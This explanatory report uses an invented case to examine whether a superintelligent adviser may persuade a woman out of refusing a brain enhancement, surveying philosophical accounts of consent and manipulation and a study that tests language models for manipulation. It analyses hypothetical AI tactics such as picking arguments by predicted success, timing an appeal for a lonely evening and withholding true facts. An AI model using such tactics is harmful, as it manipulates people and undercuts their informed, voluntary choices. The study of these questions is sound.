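# May a superintelligence argue a person out of refusing enhancement?

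## The case: a refusal, a superintelligent adviser and a predicted change of mind

A human enhancement is a change to body or mind that raises a capacity beyond what health requires. A competent adult may refuse one, just as she may refuse medical treatment, and medical ethics strongly protects her refusal against force but much less clearly against argument. Doctors, relatives and friends often try to change people's minds, and few people think that merely giving reasons wrongs anyone. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would be better at giving reasons than any of them. If such a system sincerely wanted a person's good, could it properly argue her out of refusing an enhancement, and would her agreement then carry any moral weight?

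The question involves medical ethics, theories of what is good for a person, and work in AI safety. This report uses a single invented case throughout.

### Mara's refusal

Mara is a healthy, competent adult. A clinic offers her a cognitive enhancement, a brain procedure that would raise her memory and speed of reasoning well above the normal human range. Surgeons could reverse it only within the first year. She reads the clinic's information, thinks it over for some weeks and declines. She likes the mind she has, and she does not want to hand her life to a cleverer person who, as she sees it, would not be her.

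A superintelligence that already advises her on other matters wants what is good for her and has nothing to gain from the procedure. It predicts that she would choose the enhancement if she were better informed and reflected longer. It also expects it could persuade her by argument alone. She has not asked for its opinion. We assume for now that the prediction about her preferences is accurate, the assumption most favorable to the AI.

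*Human Enhancement*, Moseley and Juengst's (2025) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reserves the term "enhancement" for biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what restores or sustains health. The same ankle surgery can therefore treat an injured cyclist and enhance a healthy one. Some writers draw the line at the normal range for the species, others at the presence of a diagnosable disease. Mara is healthy, so her procedure counts as enhancement either way, and nobody can tell her that she needs it. Enhancements also work on particular capacities and bring trade-offs, such as a longer life with a longer period of frailty. Whether a far stronger memory would be a gain for Mara depends on what she would lose and how much she would mind, so the AI has to rest its case on a claim about her preferences.

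Mara could reverse the enhancement within a year, but this gives her only limited protection. The enhanced Mara will decide in the eleventh month whether to keep it, and her satisfaction may be partly an effect of the procedure.

### What she would want if she knew more

An idealized preference is what a person would want if she were better informed and had reflected longer and more clearly. The philosopher Peter Railton made this idea precise in *Moral Realism* (1986). He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines a version of her, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ had to step into A's actual circumstances. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for herself, because A may badly need information that A+ already has.

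His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot detect by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. The facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wish follows from those facts. Railton also thinks that someone who became vividly convinced that full reflection did not support her desire would normally feel this as a reason against acting on it, even if the desire persisted and logic did not require her to give it up.

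If the AI is right, Mara's refusal resembles Lonnie's craving in that there are facts about her life with and without the enhancement that she would care about but has not taken in. But the gap between Mara and Mara-Plus is much wider than the gap in Lonnie's case, which concerned a glass of milk. Mara-Plus by definition already has powers of thought beyond anything the clinic offers, and she must judge on behalf of someone who has never had them. Railton saw some of this problem and warned that new information can disturb the desires one set out to measure. He also suggested that one might reach A+ through a series of small changes of belief if their order made no difference to the result, which he admitted was a big "if".

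Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he argued that a superintelligence should first act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished we were, where those extrapolated wishes agree. Philosophers dispute how much authority such an idealized self has over the actual one, and *On the limits of idealized values* questions whether it can provide a privileged standard of value at all.

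### What turns a yes into consent

Mara has not consented, however good the AI's prediction is. Valid consent is agreement that makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Eyal (2025) sets out the usual conditions in *Informed Consent*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: the person must be competent to decide, be informed, and agree voluntarily.

Many bioethicists think that Mara's consent is valid only if she understands the nature of the procedure, its main risks and the alternatives. The paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a much weaker requirement, that she need only know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Her consent must also be voluntary, which rules out coercion. According to Eyal, philosophers usually define coercion as getting someone's agreement by threatening to make them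 much worse off than they are now or ought to be. Manipulation can also invalidate consent, though it is harder to say when.

On Eyal's account, an intervention also tends to need more robust consent the riskier it is, the more it shapes a life, and the more controversial the values it involves. A permanent change to a healthy woman's brain would need much more than simple agreement.

A refusal needs far less than consent does to be binding. Eyal describes a patient who turns down a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. Current practice still forbids doctors to operate on him by force. Some philosophers disagree in roughly similar cases, arguing that the refusal does not express what the patient rationally desires. Eyal also mentions patients who may one day refuse interventions that reliable algorithms predict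 they will be glad to have had. He uses them to challenge the view that consent matters only because it protects the patient's welfare, since that view leaves it unclear why their refusal should count. Mara's case is very close to theirs. Under the ordinary rule, her refusal binds the clinic even if it rests on ignorance.

### What the AI could do instead

In a toy example from Yudkowsky, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this could advise him, open both boxes, hand him box B, destroy box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake and learn from it. Mara's adviser has a comparable range of choices.

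| What the AI does | Does it respect her refusal? | Does her own choice come to match the predicted one? | Does she decide by weighing reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhances her anyway | No | No, since she gets the result without choosing it | No |
| Says nothing | Yes | Only if she gets there by herself | Yes, on what she already knows |
| Answers only when asked | Yes | Only if her questions lead there | Yes |
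| Argues | Yes, until she withdraws it | Yes, if the argument works | Apparently |
| Uses non-rational influence | In form | Yes, if the influence works | No |

Enhancing her anyway would be plainly paternalistic, because the AI would replace her judgment with its own for her benefit. The rule Eyal describes forbids a substantial intervention on a competent adult who refuses it, even when it would help her and her physicians recommend it, at least where no third party is in severe danger. Enhancing her secretly, as with the diamond, would also be deceitful.

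Silence avoids all that, but if the prediction is right, Mara misses something she would have valued greatly because she lacks facts the AI could have told her. Fred at least learns to be careful when he opens an empty box, whereas Mara may never find out that she made a mistake. Answering only when asked reduces this risk and lets her start the conversation, but she can ask only about what she already suspects. Yudkowsky imagines a version of Fred who would have to answer "moral questions he doesn't know how to ask". Mara is closer to her idealized self than that Fred is to his, but she still may never have come across the considerations that would change her mind.

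Non-rational influence would not formally override her refusal. The AI might raise the subject whenever she had just forgotten a name, arrange for her to spend time with enhanced people she admires, or repeat the idea until it felt familiar. She might well say yes, but the merits of the enhancement would have little to do with why, whatever the exact definition of manipulation is.

How much room is left for argument depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, which partly measures how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to her present self. At short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Mara has already declined after an ordinary explanation, so her case is probably one of medium distance.

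Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should not go that far on someone's behalf. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". People extrapolate one another's wishes too unreliably, he wrote, and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He added that a superintelligence calls for different precautions, and a very good predictor might be reliable enough. But the precautions he proposed for the AI do not permit it to act on a prediction like this one. He wanted it to be conservative about an extrapolated yes and to listen carefully for a no, especially as distance grows. He wrote this about humanity's combined wishes and treated the details as provisional. Applied to Mara, it means that a medium-distance yes to something permanent gives the AI little authority to operate on her, though it is perhaps a good reason to talk to her.

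### Why argument looks like the way out

Talking to Mara does not override her, because she can leave the conversation and keeps her veto to the end. If the argument succeeds, her actual choice and her idealized preference agree, and nobody has to decide which should prevail. Her consent also looks sounder, since she is competent, faces no threat and knows more than she did when she refused. Doctors are already expected to do something similar. Eyal holds that a doctor who finds that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again.

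The conversation can also test the AI's prediction, but only if the argument tends to fail when the enhancement would not suit Mara. If she takes in all the facts and still says no, perhaps the AI was wrong about her. Suppose that a thoughtful friend would persuade her six times in ten if the enhancement suited her, and once in ten if it did not. Her yes then multiplies the odds that it suits her by six. Now suppose that the AI would persuade her ninety-nine times in a hundred if it suited her, and ninety-eight times if it did not. Her yes then barely changes the odds, and is evidence of little except the AI's skill at persuasion.

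Rules against the obvious abuses might not help much. Even if the AI's designers forbade it to lie, even by omission, to threaten Mara or to make her addicted to anything, it could still choose an analogy that makes a strange prospect look familiar, or lead her to the conclusion in steps that each seem small. It could also truthfully describe pleasures the enhancement would bring, perhaps stronger than any she has known, and rely largely on their appeal to persuade her. Bioethicists have a related worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds judgment, though philosophers who have examined the notion tend to think the problem is rarer than practitioners fear.

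Under rules like these, a sufficiently capable AI might get people to agree to almost anything, including by methods that would have horrified them had they thought of them beforehand. That horror alone does not seem enough to condemn a method. But if the same methods would have brought Mara to accept the opposite conclusion, her acceptance cannot justify this one. Railton's "if" also matters here, because if the order in which she changes her beliefs affects her final view, whoever chooses the order helps choose that view.

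The difficulty arises if the AI would often persuade Mara when it was mistaken about her, even if it could not persuade everyone of everything. Her refusal still prevents the surgeons from operating for as long as she maintains it. She would lose that protection if, as some people would conclude, asking for her consent is then pointless and a benevolent system should simply do what is best.

The case raises two questions. Is the influence legitimate, in the sense that the AI treats Mara properly when it argues with her this way? And if she says yes, is her consent valid, so that a surgeon may go ahead? The answers can differ. If a doctor explains a procedure honestly and patiently but the patient still misunderstands it, her consent may be defective even though the doctor has not wronged her. If a friend pesters Mara into agreeing to surgery after she has asked him to stop, he has behaved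 badly, but the surgeon may still be entitled to operate if she fully understands her choice and will stand by it.

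## What separates rational persuasion from manipulation

Rational persuasion means changing someone's attitude by giving her reasons that she recognizes and acts on. Philosophers usually contrast it with coercion and manipulation, but this contrast does not settle whether an AI that only argues with Mara has done anything wrong. The three terms do not cover every kind of influence. A job candidate may dress up for an interview to impress, though her clothes reveal very little about how she will behave once hired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that it would be odd to call this manipulation. It is also unclear whether the terms exclude one another. On some proposed definitions, an AI could manipulate Mara with a sound argument.

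### Persuading only by giving reasons

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, give four conditions that together guarantee that A has rationally persuaded B:

1. A brings it about that B adopts some attitude.
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it.
3. B adopts the attitude because she recognizes at least some of those reasons.
4. A intends all of the above.

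In Mara's case the attitude is an intention to have the procedure. For Mitchell and Douglas, a reason is a fact that actually counts in favor of an attitude, so someone who passes off a glass of poison as water gives nobody a reason to drink it. They also exclude threats and bribes. A threat creates a reason to comply, but the person making it changes the situation instead of pointing out something already true about it. The AI would fail the second condition if it told Mara it would help her less in future unless she agreed.

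In the example for the third condition, a caller urges a woman to replace her old phone because it is insecure. She doesn't care about privacy, but during the call she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new one. This is not rational persuasion, even though he gave her reasons and she decided sensibly, because his reasons played no part in her decision. The fourth condition separates persuading someone from saying something that happens to change her mind.

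Mitchell and Douglas claim only that these conditions are sufficient. They count a reason as given only if the speaker states it explicitly, because they want cases that nobody could dispute. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, thinks a full account should be less strict. A film about factory farming can give viewers reasons to think the practice is wrong even if the narrator never states them, and a viewer who changes her mind may be responding as rationally as someone who read the same case as an explicit argument. Similarly, if the AI let Mara try a simulated afternoon with the enhanced memory, she might learn something relevant that no list of facts would have told her. McKenna assesses the kind of persuasion a speaker uses separately from whether the listener responds rationally.

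Even if the AI meets all four conditions, it could still argue Mara into an enhancement that is wrong for her, because a fact can count in favor of it even when other facts outweigh that one.

### How rational persuasion can still wrong someone

Mitchell and Douglas use their definition to argue that rational persuasion can be pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it. They collect five features that philosophers have used to explain why coercion, manipulation and similar kinds of influence are wrong, and then look for these features in cases of rational persuasion. Influence may be wrong because it:

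- interferes with the person's autonomy;
- leads her to make a mistake;
- treats her as less than a moral or rational equal;
- harms her;
- comes from someone who lacks the standing to influence her in that way.

They assume that each feature does make influence wrong, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

Mara could make a mistake in this sense without believing anything false, by giving a true claim far too much weight because the AI had put it so well. The AI could also treat her as less than an equal without leading her into any mistake. Mitchell and Douglas quote the philosopher Sarah Buss, who objects that a manipulator treats his victim as a character in his own plot. Mara might reason without error in a conversation that the AI had planned at every turn. Standing to persuade someone depends on the relationship. A man may properly urge his wife to exercise more, but it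 could be presumptuous to say the same to an acquaintance. Since Mara never asked for the AI's opinion, even an honest argument could be out of place.

The AI could therefore have manipulated the person even if it only gave her reasons. Whether it did so still matters for her consent, but medical ethicists disagree about which influences are manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

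### Three conversations with Mara

Suppose the AI approaches Mara in one of three ways. Everything it tells her is true in all of them.

In an open argument, the AI tells the person that it hopes to change her mind about refusing enhancement and asks whether this is a good time. It then tells her everything it knows that is relevant to the choice, including the reasons against the enhancement, and she can end the conversation whenever she likes.

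The AI searches through thousands of possible arguments and picks the one most likely to move Mara. Her mother lost her memory in old age, and the AI argues that someone who starts with a much stronger memory can lose more of it before her daily life suffers. The argument happens to be sound. Mara knows that the AI wants to persuade her, but she doesn't know how it picked the argument.

**The lonely evening.** The AI makes the same complete case as in the open argument, but it waits for an evening when Mara is lonely because it predicts she will be more likely to agree then. It doesn't mention the timing.

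The open argument meets all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions. The chosen argument does too, as long as the point about memory loss is what persuades Mara, because the AI gave her that reason and meant her to act on it. The lonely evening case is less clear. If loneliness only makes her more willing to listen, the reasons may still be what persuades her. But if she agrees partly to keep the conversation going, the AI has persuaded her through its timing as well as its reasons, and the second condition is not met.

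### Influence she cannot see

One popular view is that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say that a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to understand what was affecting her. Some vulnerabilities are biases nearly everyone shares, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed. Others are personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

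The lonely evening fits this definition well. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum discuss a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which alleged that the company could detect when teenage users felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. An AI that has advised Mara for a long time would probably know when she was lonely without any special surveillance.

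The chosen argument is harder to classify. Mara can see the argument and think about it, but she can't see the search behind it. She could find out about the search by asking, if the AI would answer honestly. It is also not obvious that her memories of her mother are a vulnerability, since they may be what makes the prospect of losing her own memory important to her.

Manipulation is not always hidden, though. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds his own case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements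 for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but still begins to have doubts.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can allow for it when they decide. Klenk replies that Zaire's knowledge didn't protect her, and that an act shouldn't stop being manipulative just because its victim happened to notice it.

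The dispute matters for Mara because the AI can easily disclose its timing. If hiding the timing is the only problem with the lonely evening, the AI can fix it by admitting that it waited until she was lonely. That would at least give her a good reason to put off her answer. But she might be lonely enough to carry on anyway, and if Klenk is right, the AI could still be manipulating her.

### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

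Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. In Claudia Mills's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he leads Othello into groundless jealousy. Barnhill defines manipulation more broadly, as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's interest. Robert Noggle, who defended a similar view in 1996, spelled out some of the ideals: beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and a person should not pay excessive attention to something less relevant to her choice.

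Under Mills's definition, the AI does not manipulate Mara with the argument it chose, because the reason it gives her is a good one. Under Barnhill's, it might, if the argument made her dwell on memory loss far more than it warrants. But Mills's explanation of what is wrong with manipulation covers more cases than her definition. A manipulator, she writes, is "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The AI was interested in reasons in this way when it searched for whatever would move Mara, even though the one it found was good.

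Mike's guilt trip is a hard case for these views because he sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. He isn't a manipulator if manipulators must regard the state they induce as faulty, but he may be one if the guilt only has to be excessive in fact. Philosophers disagree on this, and Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent. An AI would be in Mike's position if it sincerely misjudged what was good for Mara and gave her bad reasons that it believed.

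Nagging and sulking often involve no trickery. In an influential 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases manipulation because the pressure lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as only one way to manipulate someone. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello without needing to pressure him.

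Mara relies on the AI for other advice, as the patient relies on his doctor, and may worry that refusing will disappoint it. On the lonely evening, it may also be her only company. She could then feel pressured even though the AI had made no threat, and she could feel a milder pressure even during the open argument. The AI could reduce this pressure by telling her, truthfully, that nothing else depends on her answer.

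In 2025 Noggle tried to explain both trickery and pressure as ways of inducing a mistake. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure gets her to choose against her better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. It isn't clear that pressure always works this way. A father whose teenager nags him for a new phone may decide, perhaps rightly, that peace at home is worth buying one.

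Noggle's account also implies that whether the AI manipulates Mara on the lonely evening depends on what happens in her mind. If she thinks she ought to sleep on it and says yes anyway, the AI has induced a mistake. If she weighs the reasons exactly as she would have on any other evening, it is hard to find a mistake, whatever effect the AI hoped her loneliness would have.

### Whether the influence follows her reasons

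On Massimo Renzo's account, an AI could manipulate Mara into accepting the enhancement even if it correctly predicted that she would want it on reflection, and accepting may therefore be the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his 2025 view that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. An AI that got Mara to accept out of a wish to please it would have manipulated her even if the enhancement suited her perfectly.

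Moti Gorin's account also concerns reasons, but it focuses on the process of influence. He thinks manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. Suppose a salesman on commission gives every customer whichever argument has the best record of closing sales. One customer needs the product, hears a sound argument for it, and buys because of that argument. Renzo would probably not call this manipulation, because it is hard to see how the salesman interfered with her response to her reasons. On Gorin's account it looks manipulative, because the salesman chose the argument for its sales record and would have used it just as readily if it had been a bad one.

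The objection to both accounts is that "reasons" can mean several things, for example what counts in favor of an act objectively or what does so from the person's own point of view. Mara's case depends heavily on which is meant. If the standard is her idealized preference, the AI is steering her toward what she has most reason to do. But from her current point of view, the thought that the enhanced person would not be her is also a reason to refuse, and an argument that got her to stop thinking about it would not have answered it.

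Unlike the salesman, the AI argues only because it predicts that the enhancement suits Mara, so its decision to argue depends on her reasons even if its choice of argument does not. Even if it could persuade her almost as often when the enhancement did not suit her, a defender could say that the prediction and the argument together track her reasons very well, because the AI stays silent when its prediction is unfavorable. But that accuracy would then come almost entirely from the AI's prediction, with almost no contribution from Mara's own judgment.

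Klenk has a definition that deals directly with this. An influencer acts manipulatively if and only if:

- he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have for it.

The test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had not revealed to the other person her reasons for acting. Caring whether she has such reasons is not enough. Klenk mentions parents, and officials who design choices for the public's own good, who may care a great deal about people's reasons and still choose methods because they work.

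The chosen argument fails this test because the AI ranked arguments by predicted success and would have given Mara an unsound one if it had ranked highest. The same argument, even in exactly the same words, would have passed if the AI had first discarded every argument that was misleading or irrelevant and then picked the one she would find easiest to follow. A good teacher chooses an explanation for a particular student in much the same way.

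Klenk's definition is less clear about the lonely evening, because "method" could refer to the argument or to its timing. The AI made sure that the argument gave Mara her reasons, but it also relied on her loneliness, which reveals none.

One defense of the AI is that it has to choose some argument and some time, and cannot help knowing roughly what effect each will have. Defenders of "nudges", which are subtle, non-coercive changes in how choices are presented, say something similar. A surgeon must tell a patient either that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate or that it has a 10 percent fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, but this does not entitle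 him to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Likewise, the AI may be unable to avoid knowing that Mara agrees more easily when she is lonely, but it can avoid choosing an evening for that reason.

Klenk's definition of manipulation covers much ordinary conduct. A job candidate who wears her best clothes, for example, may not care whether they reveal any reason to hire her. Klenk accepts such results because he doesn't treat manipulation as a moral term, and he suspects it is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with young children. Calling the AI manipulative in his sense therefore leaves open whether it did anything wrong.

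### Manipulation as a matter of degree

Perhaps no definition will fit every case. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, finds that rational persuasion and influence without argument are so intertwined that they are often "two sides of the same coin". Even the open argument needs an order, a tone and some examples, and each will affect Mara in ways that the argument's premises don't explain.

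Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which cases fall under by resembling clear examples. No feature or set of features is both necessary and sufficient. The central idea is that the influencer operates a person like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, an influence looks more manipulative the more it is meant to do this, gets inside the target's head, exploits her psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects she doesn't want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. The lonely evening has most of these features. The chosen argument has some, since the AI models Mara's mind closely and doesn't disclose its search, but the argument gives her a relevant reason that she can examine.

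A concept this loose also covers much that seems harmless, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier. Cohen welcomes this, and argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature is present in every case of it. Marcia Baron is closer to the common view and holds that there is a presumption against manipulation. Some contexts remove that presumption altogether, as when a player feints in a game, and urgent needs can outweigh it, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

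If Cohen is right, someone who objects to the lonely evening has to say what is wrong with it other than that it is manipulative. Mitchell and Douglas's list offers some answers. The AI may lead Mara into a mistake, and it treats her as less than a rational equal by planning around her judgment while asking her to use it.

The table applies each account to the three conversations. The philosophers did not discuss Mara, so these are the verdicts their definitions seem to imply.

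| Account of manipulation | Open argument | Chosen argument | Lonely evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Only if the hidden search exploits a vulnerability | Yes, unless she could easily work out why the AI spoke then |
| Bad reasons disguised as good (Mills) | No | No | No, since the reasons are good |
| Falling short of ideals (Barnhill) | No | If she gives the reason too much weight | If loneliness distorts her judgment |
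| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Only if refusing feels costly | Only if refusing feels costly | If she fears losing the AI's company |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | No | Probably | Probably, because of the timing |
| Interference with her response to reasons (Renzo) | No | Only if the AI means her to respond badly | If the AI counts on her judging less well |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes for the timing, no for the argument |
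| Induced mistake (Noggle) | No | If she gives the reason too much weight | If she misjudges, or acts against her better judgment |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Hardly | Partly | Largely |

Almost all the accounts accept the open argument, and most class the lonely evening as manipulation if loneliness sways the person's decision as the AI expected. The exception is Mills's definition, which doesn't cover the lonely evening and so seems too narrow.

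The accounts disagree about the chosen argument. Those that examine Mara's state of mind tend to clear the AI, since she ends up with a true belief and a good reason for it. Gorin's and Klenk's accounts, which examine how the AI selected its influence, tend to condemn it. The two approaches usually agree about ordinary speakers, because someone who doesn't care whether his arguments are good will eventually give a bad one that a careful listener can spot. The listener is less likely to spot it if the speaker can make a bad argument look as good as a sound one. If the AI can do this, Mara has more reason to care about how it selects its arguments than about whether this one happened to be sound.

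### Whether an AI must intend to manipulate

Several of these definitions require intention. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, like Renzo, say that manipulators act intentionally, and Gorin says that the failure to track reasons must be deliberate. The superintelligence in Mara's case meets this requirement, because it plans its approach and knows what it is doing. Other AI systems might not, because they might influence people in the same ways without planning anything.

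The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a website and keeps whatever increases some behavior, such as buying a product or staying on the site. The algorithm could settle on influences that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although its designers neither intended nor foresaw them. In the same way, an AI adviser that learned which conversations ended in agreement might come to raise difficult subjects on evenings when the person was lonely.

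Even among people, the intention may not have to be conscious. Baron thinks it is enough that a manipulator aims, perhaps without realizing it, to get someone else to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne argues that Joan is manipulating them without consciously intending to. People who think manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulating her relatives.

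If manipulation requires intention, an algorithm without intentions manipulates nobody. Philosophers could accept that conclusion or drop the requirement, but many will find both options unattractive. Some say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Klenk considers whether a system operates with any concern for revealing people's reasons to them. Philosophers can also focus on the designers, who may have taken too little care to prevent manipulative behavior even if they never wanted it.

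Anyone who defends an AI by saying that it has no intentions, and so cannot manipulate Mara, can't also use Mitchell and Douglas's conditions to show that it persuades her rationally. Their fourth condition requires the speaker to intend that the listener adopt an attitude because of the reasons given.

Intention matters for deciding whom to blame. But if loneliness distorts Mara's judgment, it does so just as much whether or not the AI chose that evening deliberately. Researchers could also apply Klenk's test to behavior alone, by giving a system cases in which the most relevant reason is not the most effective appeal and seeing which one it uses.

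### Definitions now applied to AI

Developers and lawmakers have begun to write their own definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind tests its models. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior. Persuasion is rational if it relies on transparent goals, relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to reflect. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens her capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

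The open argument clearly counts as rational persuasion on these definitions. The lonely evening would be manipulation if the AI was relying on Mara to reason less well. The chosen argument falls between them. The AI misrepresents nothing and doesn't hide its goal, but it picked the argument because it predicted success, so the argument might have persuaded her even if it could not withstand her scrutiny.

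Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's deliberation, and they hold that all manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes the person's beliefs or behavior to her detriment. If the AI manipulates Mara on the lonely evening, it does her process harm even if she never regrets the enhancement. Akbulut and colleagues leave aside the question of when rational persuasion may be harmful, so their tests do not cover most of Mitchell and Douglas's concerns.

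Akbulut and colleagues count how often a model uses manipulative cues, and separately measure whether participants change their beliefs or behavior. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because legitimate persuasion may account for some of the change. They do not try to establish what the model intends, although their definition includes the word "deliberately".

In one version of their experiments, they give the model a covert goal and tell it to use particular manipulative cues. In another, they give it a covert goal without telling it to use those cues, and instruct it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. But they define rational persuasion as requiring transparent goals, so a model that avoided every cue on their list would still not be persuading anyone rationally if it hid its goal.

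European law gives much more weight to outcomes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". A voluntary European code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

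Neither the open argument nor the chosen argument uses a subliminal technique. Making the argument on a lonely evening exploits a vulnerability in the everyday sense, though a court might not regard a passing mood as one. Even if a court did, the prohibition as Akbulut and colleagues describe it would probably not apply if the enhancement suited Mara and she was glad of it. If the AI's prediction was wrong, an unwanted and permanent change to her brain could well count as significant harm. The same conduct could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending largely on whether the AI was right about her, which she cannot check when she has to decide.

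Other developers, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, also refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas in published documents about their models. A developer who wanted to keep the AI from approaching Mara on a lonely evening would need a rule about how it chooses its arguments and when to make them. A rule against lying would not prevent this, nor would a rule against significant harm if the AI was confident it was right about her.

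## Persuading with true reasons that have been selected

An adviser who never says anything false still decides which true things to say. Suppose that one in five people who have the enhancement report in the first few months that they feel like somebody else. The feeling nearly always fades within a year, and hardly any of them regret the procedure. The AI knows this, and it knows that Mara refused partly because the enhanced person would not be her. It expects her to fix on the one in five and ignore how rarely the feeling lasts or people regret the procedure. It thinks that would be a mistake, so it makes an honest case for the enhancement without mentioning the feeling. This could still be rational persuasion by Mitchell and Douglas's four conditions, since every reason it gives her is genuine and she acts on those reasons.

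### Leaving out a fact because it might mislead

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation". In his example, Anna is arguing with Bob for a strongly pro-choice view of abortion. She knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she doesn't mention them. On Breakey's definition, a speaker rationally manipulates a listener if and only if:

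1. she aims to persuade him of a thesis;
2. she believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified;
3. she knows of some correct information that she suspects he might take as important evidence against it;
4. she deliberately keeps this information from him, because she worries it could mislead him into rejecting the thesis;
5. he has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The AI's silence about the one in five clearly meets the first four conditions. Breakey also counts putting information in the fine print as suppression if the speaker does it to keep the listener from noticing. He allows a speaker to dwell on the points she thinks strongest, and to skip others when time is short. But that excuse no longer holds in long or repeated conversations, and Mara talks to her adviser often.

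The last condition depends on what Mara expects. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence about a defendant's past from them, and customers know that salespeople mention only what helps the sale, so both can allow for what they aren't hearing. Mara has had no such warning from an AI that she relies on for advice. Her position is more like one of Breakey's examples, in which a car buyer's best friend sells cars. The friend's job suggests a sales pitch, but the friendship gives the buyer reason to expect frankness.

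The AI could warn Mara that it will leave out any facts it expects her to overrate. She would presumably ask what those facts were. Breakey uses this kind of warning to test the practice, which works only as long as the listener doesn't know about it.

### Breakey's objections and the AI's defense

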